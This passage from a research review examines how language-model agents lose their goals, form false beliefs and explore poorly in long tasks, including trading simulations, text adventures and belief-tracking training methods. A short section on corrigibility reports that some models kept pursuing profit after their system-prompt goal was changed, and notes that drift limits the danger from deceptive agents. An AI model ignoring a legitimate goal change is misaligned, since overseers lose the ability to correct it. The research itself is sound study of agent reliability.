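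To test copying, the researchers kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies, its tool calls and their results with random strings. An agent that copied these would write nonsense instead of trading, which would give it the maximum drift score. Scores rose as the number of nonsense replies grew, and models that had drifted more in the original test also tended to score higher here. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the result "only suggestive evidence", although they later describe copying as the primary mechanism. The test is better evidence that a long pattern can override instructions than it is an explanation for a preference for profit, because an agent that writes nonsense hasn't adopted another goal.

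The other possible explanation was that better agents keep reminding themselves of the system goal. To test it, Arike and colleagues swapped the records of the temporary phase between the most stable model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the least stable, GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude's record than from its own. Claude made some purchases that didn't fit its goal after GPT-4o mini's record, but none after its own. Most of these differences were not significant either, and Claude remained much more stable than GPT-4o mini when both continued from the same record. Reminders in Claude's record could explain GPT-4o mini's improvement, but so could a better pattern of actions to copy.

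The running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues more cleanly separates the effect of a history's length from the effect of its content. Even with a fully correct history, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Models with more than 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy this way, but planted errors still made them less accurate. Removing earlier turns from the context reduced the effect of past errors. These results support the idea that models generally tend to copy from their context, but the task measures arithmetic accuracy and gives the model no second goal to adopt.

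### Drift inherited from another agent

Newer models do much better in the trading simulation until they have to continue a run that has already gone wrong. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without thinking, along with the older GPT-4o mini. They used a forceful prompt and generally ran each trading test 10 times. Their score depends on what the agent owns at step t, so an agent can recover from earlier mistakes:

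GDₜ = 0.5 − 0.5 · (B_system − B_misaligned) / B_total

B_system is the money invested in stocks that fit the system goal, B_misaligned is the money invested in other stocks, and B_total is the total budget. The score is 0 if the agent invests the whole budget in stocks that fit the goal, 1 if it invests the whole budget in other stocks, and 0.5 if it invests nothing.

Every model except GPT-4o mini had a goal-drift score close to zero when its goal was profit and it faced 30 steps of pressure to protect the environment. Menon and colleagues then had each of the other models continue, for 10 steps, a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. They repeated this with a run in which GPT-4o mini had temporarily been given the environmental goal and had then taken 10 more steps after that phase ended.

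| Situation | Models that consistently kept or recovered the right goal |
|---|---|
| 30 steps of direct pressure | All except GPT-4o mini |
| Continuing a drifted run after 30 steps of pressure | GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini |
| Continuing a run with a 16-step temporary goal | GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking |
| Continuing a run with a 32-step temporary goal | GPT-5.1 |

After the pressure run, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking usually moved even further from the goal. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude mostly recognised the right goal but had trouble acting on it. In the temporary-goal tests, most models kept the environmental stocks that GPT-4o mini had bought but put new money into profitable stocks, so they had evidently not forgotten the goal. Menon and colleagues still count keeping the old stocks as drift because the prompt told the agent to use its entire budget,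 including money tied up in stocks.

Some of this may come from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini consistently recovered fully after the pressure run when its instructions included the sentence about using the entire budget, but did not recover fully without it. The sentence made little difference for most other models.

These results fit the idea that agents copy what they find in the context, but messages in the simulation could also explain them. An agent that drifts receives messages praising its new direction. The model that takes over can read this praise and might reasonably conclude that the firm now wants something else. Running the same history without the praise would help separate the two explanations. The pressure test also relies on a single run by GPT-4o mini, and another run might have misled different models.

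A model's tendency to obey the system prompt over later messages didn't reliably predict its resistance to drift. When a user message contradicted the system goal, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, although it was among the models most prone to inherit drift. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the user.

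### A test in an emergency room

Menon and colleagues also tested the models outside the trading simulation, with five runs per experiment. In this test, the agent orders the queue in an emergency room, and its system goal is to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. The deaths of critically ill patients and messages from administrators push it to treat the most urgent cases first. Drift is the number of wrongly ordered pairs divided by the largest number possible for that queue. With two insured and two uninsured patients, up to four pairs can be wrong. If one uninsured patient is at the front of the queue and the other at the back, two pairs are wrong and the score is 0.5.

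Most newer models resisted 45 steps of pressure, though less steadily than in the trading simulation. The exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking. Inherited drift was also much weaker here. Only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after taking over the pressure run. After a temporary goal, only Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully.

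Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, so an agent is less likely to get confused. The values involved could also matter. An agent that moves a dying patient ahead of an insured one may remember its instructions but object to them, and the score can't distinguish this from losing the goal.

### Does more reasoning make drift worse?

Long reasoning could plausibly cause goal drift. It takes up space in the context, so the harness may have to cut or summarise the instruction sooner. Reasoning about a subgoal also stays in the context, where the agent might copy it. Over-exploration could have a similar effect. An agent that spends 60 steps mapping a forest before making a pickaxe is in much the same position as a trading agent that spends 60 steps on a temporary goal.

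Most of the evidence, however, suggests that reasoning reduces drift. After the pressure run, models with thinking inherited less drift than those without it. When Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to emissions halfway through a run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopted the new goal only with thinking on. Thinking did not help Claude after a temporary goal, and it may have done harm in the emergency room test, where Claude drifted under direct pressure with thinking on but not with it off. These tests compare thinking with no thinking, so they don't show whether a long trace causes more drift than a short one.

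Planted errors had little effect on reasoning models in the running-total task. Sinha and colleagues found that the models' traces didn't refer back to earlier answers, which may have protected them. But an agent on a long task can't always ignore its record, because it needs to know what it has already built or searched.

Another way to look for a cause is to restate the goal, which should help if agents drift because the instruction has become distant or less prominent. In *StateAct*, Rozanov and Rei (2024) had agents write out the goal before every action, with or without a description of their location and inventory. The table gives average scores for five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

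| What the agent writes before each action | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Goal and thought | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| State and thought | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Goal, state and thought | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

Restating the goal helped in ALFWorld whether or not the agent also tracked its state. In TextCraft it helped agents that wrote only thoughts but slightly hurt those that also tracked their state, and in WebShop the pattern was reversed. These scores measure task success, so they can't show whether the agents had been losing their goal. Rozanov and Rei report that restating the goal helps most in long runs, but they appear to group runs by how long each agent took, and a run can be long because the agent is failing.

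In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured behaviour more directly, though in short conversations. Three open models played customers who each had a goal, such as changing a flight. At every turn, the team compared the model's probabilities for its next words with those of GPT-4.1, which stood in for a customer that keeps to its goal. The divergence between them levelled off instead of growing without limit. Reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered it, though in some cases it rose again later. For Llama 3.1 8B, the reminders reduced the estimated long-run divergence from 20.4 to 17.6.

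Dongre and colleagues estimate this level by fitting a line to the change in divergence D from one turn to the next:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b·Dₜ

If b is negative, the average change in divergence is zero at D = −a/b. They interpret a negative b as a force that pulls the model back towards its goal, the opposite of a belief trap, in which large errors grow. But b would also be negative if the divergence varied at random around a fixed average, because a lower value would usually follow an unusually high one. The drop in divergence after a reminder is better evidence that the model can be brought back to its goal. Even so, divergence doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost its goal, because a customer that phrases a request differently from GPT-4.1 may have the same goal.

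The link between overthinking and goal drift is plausible but untested, because none of these studies varies the length of reasoning or the amount of exploration while holding the rest of the run fixed. An experiment could test the effect of reasoning length by giving an agent the same actions and observations with short reasoning traces in one version and long ones in another, then measuring how well it keeps to its goal.

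### Long software projects with newer models

Today's strongest models can keep working on the right task for hours when nothing pushes them towards another. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build browser games from an empty folder. A typical run took about a thousand model calls. The researchers divided each run into quarters and had a language model judge whether sampled operations still served the task. The table shows the results for the largest games.

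| Operations that served the task | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 84.5% | 94.0% | 98.8% | 96.2% |

Most of Kimi K3's lapses across all games were breaches of working rules, such as starting to code when it should only have planned. GPT-6.1 Sol followed its original plan less closely in the last quarter of the largest games, at 91.4%, but nearly all of its departures still served the task. Often it was doing work approved after it had written the plan. A departure from the plan is therefore a poor sign of drift if the task has changed.

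All three models ran at their highest reasoning setting, so extensive reasoning doesn't always make an agent lose its goal. But Bai and colleagues did not compare lower settings, and their agents faced no competing goal. The measure would also miss some cases in which a subgoal takes over. If an agent spent hours polishing the game's menu, every operation could still count as serving the task.

### When holding on to a goal is a problem

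Eliminating goal drift doesn't necessarily make an agent safer. Menon and colleagues point out that drift currently limits the danger from deceptive or manipulative agents, because an agent that can't keep a harmful goal is less able to carry out a long plan. They add that agents more resistant to drift may lack corrigibility, meaning openness to correction by the people responsible for them.

Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in the system prompt to reducing emissions without sending a message to announce the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. They may not have noticed the change, or they may have given more weight to their own earlier actions or to the simulation's messages, which now pushed them towards profit.

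The GPT models adopted the new goal at once, despite those messages. GPT-5.1 had also been the most resistant to inherited drift, so an agent can resist pressure and still accept a legitimate change. But both goals came from the system prompt, so the test is weak evidence of how an agent would respond to correction if its goal came from training.

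## What long text games show

Experiments on false beliefs, poor exploration and goal drift mostly study one failure at a time. All three failures can occur in a single run of a long adventure game, because the player has to discover hidden facts, keep track of them and return to the main goal after many detours. Without hints, the best model of 2025 passed just over a third of the checkpoints in such games. Newer models have improved quickly on a related set of puzzle games. However, you can rarely tell from a final score which failure stopped an agent.

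### Five hundred steps in an Infocom adventure

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 25 Infocom text adventures. Finishing one can take a person more than 30 hours and hundreds of exact commands. On each turn, the model receives the complete history of the run, which can exceed 100,000 tokens, then reasons briefly in writing and gives one command. The harness provides no map or notepad. A run ends when the agent finishes the game or reaches 500 steps, because longer runs added very little progress.

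The harness also saves the game at every step, so the agent can return to any earlier point. Agents played notably better with this feature. It makes exploration less risky, because an agent whose experiment kills the character loses only the steps the experiment took.

Each model plays every game once without help and once with Infocom's official hint booklets in its context. The booklets offer graded and often cryptic hints, not a list of commands.

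Phan and colleagues don't use the games' own points, which often reward exploration or repeated play more than progress through the story. They marked checkpoints that a player has to pass to finish each game. The progress score for game g is

P_g = maxₜ (share of checkpoints completed at step t),

and the benchmark score is the average over the 25 games. The maximum matters because agents can go back. An agent that reaches 40%, restores an earlier save and ends at 25% still scores 40%.

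The harm score adds up the severity of every harmful action in a game, then averages the totals across games. It counts an action as harmful even if something else might justify it. The total grows with the number of steps, so Phan and colleagues recommend dividing it by that number to compare runs of different lengths.

| Model | Progress without hints | Progress with hints | Harm without hints | Harm with hints |
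|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 71.2% | 17.2 | 21.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 19.1 | 22.1 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 61.4% | 30.4 | 31.4 |
| o3 | 30.9% | 60.4% | 18.7 | 17.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 15.9 | 25.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.2% | 23.8% | 15.4 | 23.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12.0% | 18.1% | 21.2 | 13.8 |

Hints nearly doubled GPT-5's progress. They supply facts that a player would otherwise have to discover, so without them GPT-5 probably got stuck largely because it didn't know what a puzzle required. Even with hints, it missed 29% of the checkpoints, and in those cases it must have misread the hints, lost track of the game or run out of steps. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b gained less than 10 points, perhaps because they couldn't use a long booklet, which also lengthens the context.

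The harm score rose with hints for most of these models, perhaps because an agent that gets further in a story has more opportunities to do harm. But progress can't explain why Grok 4's harm score was over 60% higher than o3's without hints, since the two models got equally far. Each condition was run only once, so smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Lost items and lost routes

As the context grew, agents often formed false beliefs about their own past. Some believed they had picked up an item when they hadn't, like the invented agent that wrote "I have the key now". In *Zork I*, the models dropped a matchbook in the Atlantis Room but later gave its location as the Studio.

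In *Wishbringer*, the player climbs a cliff and later has to get back down by retracing the route in reverse. Most models failed to work this out, although their context contained every direction they needed. *TextQuests* (2025), a Hugging Face post about the benchmark, reports that all the frontier models also struggled in the maze in *Zork I*. Phan and colleagues conclude that models have a basic difficulty building and using a mental map.

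Agents also got stuck in loops and repeated earlier actions more often as the history grew, much as agents in the trading simulation may have copied patterns from their context. In both the matchbook and the cliff cases, the model had the relevant text but didn't use it. The paper gives examples but no counts, so it doesn't show how much each kind of error reduced progress.

### Synthetic games and games written for people

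TALES can be used to compare software-generated games with games that people wrote for entertainment. Cui and colleagues tested 34 models available by early 2025, with a limit of 100 steps. The table gives the best average score, out of 100, in each set of games. TextWorldExpress is a faster version of TextWorld with a stricter parser, the program that interprets the player's commands.

| Games | Average length of solution | Best model without reasoning | Best reasoning model |
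|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | 13.7 steps | 95.5 | 100.0 |
| TextWorldExpress | 33.1 steps | 81.6 | 91.8 |
| ALFWorld | 5.8 steps | 75.0 | 83.3 |
| ScienceWorld | 41.7 steps | 82.3 | 80.1 |
| Jericho (written for people) | 87.2 steps | 9.5 | 13.4 |

The step limit exaggerates the contrast, because the Jericho score of 13.4 is about a quarter of the 57 points a perfect player could earn within that limit. But solution length alone doesn't explain the drop, since agents scored about 80 in ScienceWorld, where solutions are roughly half as long.

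Cui and colleagues also used a game called Simon Says to check whether models can follow instructions for that long. In its hardest form, the player receives a list of 100 commands at the start and has to enter them in order. Any mistake restarts the game. Nearly all the models that the team examined in detail scored close to the maximum, yet they did badly in *Zork I*, where they had to work out for themselves which commands to give.

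Across all models, scores on Simon Says correlated strongly with scores on the rest of TALES (r = 0.83). The correlation may just reflect general ability. One model, o1, scored much lower than its peers on the hardest version of Simon Says but had the best ScienceWorld score of the reasoning models.

The transcripts contain several of the failures found in shorter tests. In ScienceWorld, agents sometimes failed to pick up an object because they worded the command badly, then left the room without trying again. In *Zork I*, even strong agents repeated failed actions or cycled between the same few places. Some spent a long time trying to open a door after they had found another way in.

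Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reasoned before each action, often relied on outdated or false information later in a game. The harness may have contributed to this by deleting the model's reasoning after every step. The model sometimes contradicted its earlier conclusions.

### Games that no model has read about

Another drawback of using old adventure games as tests is that models may have read their solutions. *AgentOdyssey* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a language model to create new games from a base game written by a person. The model edits the code to add new places, objects and characters, then new rules, and finally new quests. Software checks the code, runs the game with simple agents, such as one that acts at random, and sends any errors back for repair. People also playtest the games. Before using a game, the team asks language models multiple-choice questions about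 it and discards the game if they answer too many correctly without having played.

These worlds change even if the agent does nothing. Each step takes ten minutes of game time. Enemies are stronger between midnight and 1 a.m. and weaker between noon and 1 p.m., but a player has to infer this from experience. The player must complete the stages of the main quest in order.

Zhang and colleagues ran four agents on six games for up to 500 steps each. Three used GPT-5 with different kinds of memory. One kept its full history in context, another saw only recent steps, and a third saw recent steps plus a few relevant older ones from a database. The fourth used Qwen3-4B, a small model, and trained on its own experience while it played. The table shows how many stages each agent completed.

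| Agent | Remnant | Mark | Metropolis | Saltglass | Quarantine | Robot Kingdom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, full history | 3 of 24 | 17 of 17 | 9 of 21 | 6 of 8 | 13 of 28 | 2 of 21 | 47.7% |
| GPT-5, recent steps and database | 2 of 24 | 11 of 17 | 8 of 21 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 28 | 1 of 21 | 30.0% |
| GPT-5, recent steps | 1 of 24 | 11 of 17 | 4 of 21 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 28 | 1 of 21 | 24.1% |
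| Qwen3-4B, trained during play | 1 of 24 | 7 of 17 | 7 of 21 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 28 | 1 of 21 | 19.3% |

The averages hide large differences between games. GPT-5, given its full history, finished Mark in 192 steps but got through less than a tenth of Robot Kingdom. In Remnant, Claude Opus 4.6 did best among several newer models but still fell short of the human result of 9 stages.

### Objects left behind and goals left unfinished

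In the transcripts, agents explored narrowly and often left behind objects not directly related to the current stage, including ingredients they would need for crafting later. In Remnant, GPT-5 with its full history collected 18 of the 83 kinds of object and visited 4 of the 18 areas, compared with 10 areas in the human result. Its accuracy on questions about the game world rose from 36.5% before play to 71.3% afterwards. Most of that rise came in the first 300 steps, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the later slowdown to a lack of further exploration.

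Agents also used up turns repeating actions that the game had already refused. During a fight, for example, some kept trying to enter an area that was off limits in combat. Even agents with every earlier error message in their context did this. The benchmark's "invalid-action rate" doesn't measure this problem because it counts only commands with the wrong format. GPT-5 with its full history had a rate of 0.00, but it could still have tried any number of impossible actions.

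The third problem was switching between goals. Agents handled immediate subgoals well but often failed to return to the main quest after completing them. This resembles the agent that keeps cutting wood after it has enough for a pickaxe. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation by changing one factor at a time, so some agents may have failed to return because they wrongly believed the stage was finished.

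Forgetting what had happened was probably not the main reason GPT-5 failed in Remnant. With its full history in context, it correctly answered 91.8% of multiple-choice questions about its own run, but it completed only 3 of 24 stages. Ding and colleagues found a similar gap in ALFWorld, where a model could pick out past observations when asked but still repeated its actions.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how varied an agent's actions were and linked a fall in variety to stalled progress. But more variety doesn't necessarily mean better exploration. In Quarantine, the Qwen3-4B agent had the most varied actions of the four agents and completed the fewest stages.

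### Discovering the rules in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle games without instructions. An agent has to work out by playing what its actions do and what counts as winning, so the games test discovery more directly than a text adventure does. ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports that the best score was 0.50% at the benchmark's release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). In September, the foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's own context management (ARC Prize Foundation, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

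ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two earlier models of 2026 failed. Claude Opus 4.7 was good at finding simple rules, and in one game it recognised a mirrored layout almost immediately. But it also quickly adopted false rules and acted on them, and in another game it committed to a mistaken theory involving a timer. It would need to test its ideas more. GPT-5.5, by contrast, failed to turn its observations into a compact theory.

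The analysis also identifies a way false beliefs can persist that the belief-trap theory doesn't cover. Models sometimes won a level without understanding why, then carried their misconception into the next one. Suppose an agent presses a blue switch and then steps on a tile, which opens a door, but the agent thinks the switch opened it. Winning the level seems to confirm this, so the agent searches for blue switches on the next level. Testing the switch alone would have revealed the mistake, but the agent has no obvious reason to do that after winning.

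### What the gap between harnesses shows

GPT-6 Astra's two scores differ by 37.2 points, although the model is the same. The Standard score therefore understates what Astra can discover with suitable support. El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue more generally in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that prompts, settings and the surrounding software are part of what an agent evaluation measures. The Standard harness is better for comparing developers because it doesn't depend on one developer's software. The other score is closer to what a user of that developer's full system might get.

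Astra may have lost 37 points for reasons other than forgetting. Context management determines which text reaches the model. It might preserve old observations, remove distracting clutter, or keep earlier reasoning so that the agent can continue a plan. Only preserving old observations is memory of the environment in the ordinary sense. OpenAI's software may also suit the way the company trained Astra, just as native function calling suited o1 in the overthinking study. Each score measures a whole package, so comparing the two can't separate these effects.

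In a cleaner test, Zhang and colleagues kept the harness fixed and varied only how much history they gave GPT-5 in Remnant.

| Past steps in context | Stages completed | Areas visited | Kinds of object collected | Questions about its own run answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 20.8% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 36.9% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 58.7% |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 17 | 36.6% |
| 20 | 1 | 7 | 18 | 37.6% |
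| All | 3 | 4 | 18 | 91.8% |

More history helped the agent complete stages, but the agent with 20 past steps visited more areas than the one with its full history. The full history also used about 52,000 tokens per step, compared with 7,000 for 20 past steps. These results appear to come from single runs, and the memory scores are noisy. Zhang and colleagues ran another GPT-5 agent three times in Remnant, and it completed one stage each time but correctly answered between 61% and 84% of the questions about its own run.

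### Early failures in newer models

The published TextQuests and TALES scores are for models from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have counted how often 2026 models lose items or forget routes. There is better evidence that models fail to learn from experience. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had models play *Earthborne Rangers*, a long card game, up to 30 times in a row. It gave them the rulebook, a card database and a map, and told them that only the last fifth of their attempts would count, so they could use the earlier ones to experiment.

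Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over 30 attempts and stayed far below the expert human score of 20 out of 21. The harness compacts the context when it becomes too long, and after that the agent can keep specific information only through its notes. A shortage of context doesn't seem to be the main obstacle for most models, since only the Claude Fable models benefited significantly when Epoch AI allowed more text before compaction. The agents may have written poor notes, or tried too few new strategies to have anything useful to write down.

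Short adventures are becoming easier for language models. In *My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, James describes a game he wrote to test new models. It has ten rooms, three keys and a room that the player rotates with a crank elsewhere. Claude Opus 5 solved it. This is one small game, but the player must find objects, track a changing layout and return to a distant door.

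### Remembered solutions and rejected commands

Scores on famous games are hard to interpret because models may remember the solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned *Zork* many times in its reasoning while playing *Zork I*, and Cui and colleagues strongly suspect that models had trained on transcripts of the game. The best agents still earned less than half of the available points. If the models did know the game, their low scores are stronger evidence of a weakness, but high scores would be weaker evidence of good exploration, since an agent could remember where the lamp is instead of searching for it.

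This also matters for TextQuests, whose games have been in circulation since the 1980s. The models may have read the games' hint booklets before the test. New games reduce the problem but don't remove all prior knowledge. Before playing Remnant, GPT-5 correctly answered 30% to 37% of the questions about it, through lucky guesses, familiarity with similar games or both. James had also been writing publicly about his game since April 2026.

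A game's parser may also reject a good idea because the player used the wrong words. If an agent types "light lamp" and the game accepts only "turn on lantern", the agent may wrongly conclude that the lamp is broken. BetaNews reports that models in one informal test often failed to use a game's exact object names and wasted turns as a result.

ALFWorld's uninformative error message causes similar trouble. The agent can carry only one object at a time, but it gets no explanation when it tries to pick up a second. Agents often picked up something only loosely related to the task and then didn't realise that they had to put it down. A person might discover the rule by experimenting, so part of this failure is poor exploration, but a more informative message would make that exploration unnecessary.

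Parsing problems can't explain GPT-5's results in Remnant, because the engine parsed essentially all of its commands. Such problems are a serious concern for small models. Qwen3-4B with its full history had an invalid-action rate of 28% in the same game.

Step limits can also give sensible play a low score. The informal test, from Entropic Thoughts' *Evaluating LLMs Playing Text Adventures*, counts how many early achievements a model collects in a fixed number of turns. Its author wouldn't be surprised to score zero, noting that even a skilled player may prefer to look around at first.

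### One score, several failures

Agents can get stuck for different reasons and still get the same progress score. Suppose three agents have each passed 30% of the checkpoints and are stuck outside the same dark cellar. The lamp they need was in the attic. The first agent explored too little and never searched the attic. The second saw the lamp there and wrongly believes that it took it. The third has the lamp but has lost its goal, and is still collecting bottles for a puzzle that it has already solved.

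AgentOdyssey's extra measures partly distinguish these cases. Low coverage of areas and objects would suggest the first agent, and wrong answers about its own run would suggest the second. The third is harder to identify, because an agent can know everything about its past and surroundings and still pursue the wrong goal. One failure can also cause another. An agent that wrongly believes it has the lamp has no reason to go back to the attic, so it would also show low coverage.

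The automatic saves in TextQuests would allow a more direct test of why agents get stuck. Researchers could restore the game to the point where an agent got stuck and continue the run in three versions. One would add the location of the lamp, another an accurate list of what the agent is carrying, and the third a reminder of the goal. If the agent made progress only with the list, it probably got stuck because of a false belief about what it was carrying. The hint booklets are a rough form of the first version, but no published experiment seems to compare all three.

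## Methods that check beliefs against the environment

An agent that wrongly believes it has the lamp could check its inventory, but nothing prompts it to. Four methods from May and June 2026 are designed to make agents check their beliefs. Agent-BRACE has the agent write down how sure it is of each belief, and ReBel rewards beliefs that agree with later observations. EnvProbe uses some of the agent's steps to test the beliefs most likely to matter, and MAP has the agent survey its surroundings before it starts the task. All four did well in their developers' tests, but some of the comparisons were uneven.

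To see how these methods differ, suppose an agent needs a key to leave a house whose owner has moved away. At step 4 it passes a closed chest in the bedroom. It reasons that the owner took everything and concludes that the chest is empty, but the key is inside.

### Writing down how sure the agent is

Agent-BRACE splits the agent into two language models. At every step, the belief model receives the goal, the previous list of beliefs and the new observation, and rewrites the list. Each entry is one claim with one of seven labels: confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. The policy model receives the goal, the list and the latest observation, and outputs an action. It is not given the full history, so its context stays about the same length however long the run lasts.

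The belief model's instructions reserve "confirmed" for what the agent observed on that turn. They also forbid plans in the list, which should make it harder for an intention to be recorded as a fact. The belief model should therefore label the claim that the unopened chest is empty as "possible" at most. That gives the policy model a reason to open the chest, so Agent-BRACE could catch the error at step 4. If the belief model writes "confirmed" instead, nothing in the procedure makes the agent open the chest. The policy model can't detect the mistake either, because it has no history showing that the chest stayed closed.

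Both models learn by PPO. The policy model earns 1 for success, and the belief model earns

r = r_format · ¼ · (r_tracking + r_correct + r_diversity + r_success).

A badly formatted list sets r_format to zero, which cancels the rest. For r_correct, a third language model compares the claims with the game's true state, so this training needs a simulator that reveals it. The tracking reward is

r_tracking = new / (new + missing) · (1 − stale / total).

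Suppose the agent opens the chest and observes two new facts, that the chest is open and that the key is in it. The belief model records that the chest is open but misses the key, and keeps "the chest is empty" in a list of eight claims. It scores 1/2 · 7/8 = 0.44 for tracking, while a correct update would score 1. The diversity reward is highest when the model uses all seven labels equally often. This discourages the model from marking everything as certain, but it also penalises an agent that has good reason to be certain.

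*Agent-BRACE* trained two small models on Quest, a set of TextWorld games about finding keys and objects in the right order, with at most 15 turns per game. It tested them on 200 harder games each of Quest, Treasure (finding an object in a maze) and Cooking (finding and following a recipe), with up to 100 turns per game. One baseline, MEM1, keeps a compact memory that it rewrites as it goes.

| Method | Quest, Qwen3-4B | Treasure, Qwen3-4B | Cooking, Qwen3-4B | Average, Qwen3-4B | Average, Qwen2.5-3B |
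|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 61.5% | 65.0% | 69.5% | 65.3% | 4.7% |
| ReAct, untrained | 60.5% | 69.5% | 13.5% | 47.8% | 29.2% |
| ReAct, trained | 75.5% | 74.0% | 13.0% | 54.2% | 45.3% |
| Actions only, trained | 74.0% | 72.5% | 75.5% | 74.0% | 58.3% |
| MEM1 | 61.5% | 63.5% | 10.0% | 45.0% | 37.3% |
| PABU | 82.2% | 73.5% | 32.5% | 62.7% | 59.5% |
| Agent-BRACE | 88.0% | 81.0% | 69.0% | 79.3% | 72.8% |

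Agent-BRACE had the best average with both models, but on Cooking with Qwen3-4B it did worse than the trained agent that only output actions, and no better than the untrained model.

The methods had the same turn limit but apparently used different numbers of turns. Untrained ReAct lost 39.5% of its Quest games with Qwen3-4B. If those games had run to the limit, it would have averaged at least 39.5 steps per game, but it averaged 12.6. MEM1 lost 90% of its Cooking games and averaged 10 steps. Some of these games may have ended early because the agent ran out of context, as ReAct's history grows at every step. Part of Agent-BRACE's lead may therefore come from being able to keep playing, which a good summary could also allow.

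Reducing the seven labels to "confirmed" and "unknown" lowered the average from 79.3% to 65.3% with Qwen3-4B and from 72.8% to 68.3% with Qwen2.5-3B, so the finer labels seem to help. The benefit of rewarding accuracy is less clear. Without the two rewards for tracking and correctness, Qwen3-4B fell to 72.0% on both Quest and Treasure but rose to 82.0% on Cooking.

The paper's main measure, the Brier score, understates how reliable the labels were. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the probability a label represents and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The score fell from 0.40 at the start of a run to 0.28 by step 14. That is still worse than the 0.25 that constant guesses of 50% would earn, although the paper describes it as well below 0.25. The score is misleadingly high because the calculation treats "unknown" as certainty that a claim is false (p = 0), when more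 than half of such claims were true. A language model judged at least 95% of the claims marked "confirmed" to be true.

The method helped less in ALFWorld. With Qwen3-4B, it completed 30.7% of tasks, compared with 27.9% for the trained agent that only output actions, and it took about twice as many steps.

### Rewarding beliefs that later prove right

ReBel uses later observations to judge beliefs. In this method, which Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions*, describe, the model receives the task, its two latest actions, its previous belief and the current observation. It writes a new belief, a short thought and an action. The belief marks each of a fixed set of statements about the environment as true or false. After the action, the agent earns

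r = Σₖ mₖCₖ / Σₖ mₖ,

where mₖ is 1 if the new observation can settle statement k, and Cₖ is 1 if the belief agrees with it. If the observation settles two statements and the agent was right about one, the reward is 0.5. Statements that the observation can't settle don't count. They wait in a buffer, and when a later observation settles one, the reward goes to the step where the agent wrote it.

An agent may state at step 4 that "the chest is empty" before it can check. If it opens the chest at step 25 and finds something inside, ReBel lowers the reward for step 4. If it never opens the chest, ReBel doesn't penalise the false belief, so training could even encourage agents to avoid checking. ReBel also works only during training, so it can make an agent less prone to such guesses but won't correct one during a later run.

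The wording of the statements also matters, because the buffer holds only statements the agent marks as true. If the statement were "the key is in the chest" and the agent marked it as false, the same mistake would never enter the buffer. The agent also can't mark a statement as unknown, although the paper's theoretical appendix allows a third value.

ReBel compares whole attempts, as GRPO does, but it also groups steps at which the agent wrote the same belief and compares what followed. If the agent often wrote that it had no key and hadn't yet searched the bedroom, training can favour going to the bedroom over other actions. The comparison is less informative when the shared belief is true in some runs and false in others, because the results then differ for reasons unrelated to the action.

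Tang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 128 ALFWorld tasks, with a limit of 30 steps. The model solved 93.2% of them when trained with ReBel, averaged over three runs. It solved 86.7% with GiGPO, which groups steps by observation instead of belief, and 72.8% with GRPO. Before the ReBel training, the model learned the output format from 390 expert runs. It solved only 3.6% of the tasks after that supervised training alone, so its success came almost entirely from reinforcement learning.

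The step limits were equal, but the training was not. The competing methods had no expert runs, though they trained for 150 rounds and ReBel for 100. ReBel also writes a belief at every step, and the paper doesn't match the methods on tokens. A fairer comparison starts every version from the same supervised model and trains each for 100 rounds:

| Version | ALFWorld tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 60.9% |
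| With written beliefs | 78.1% |
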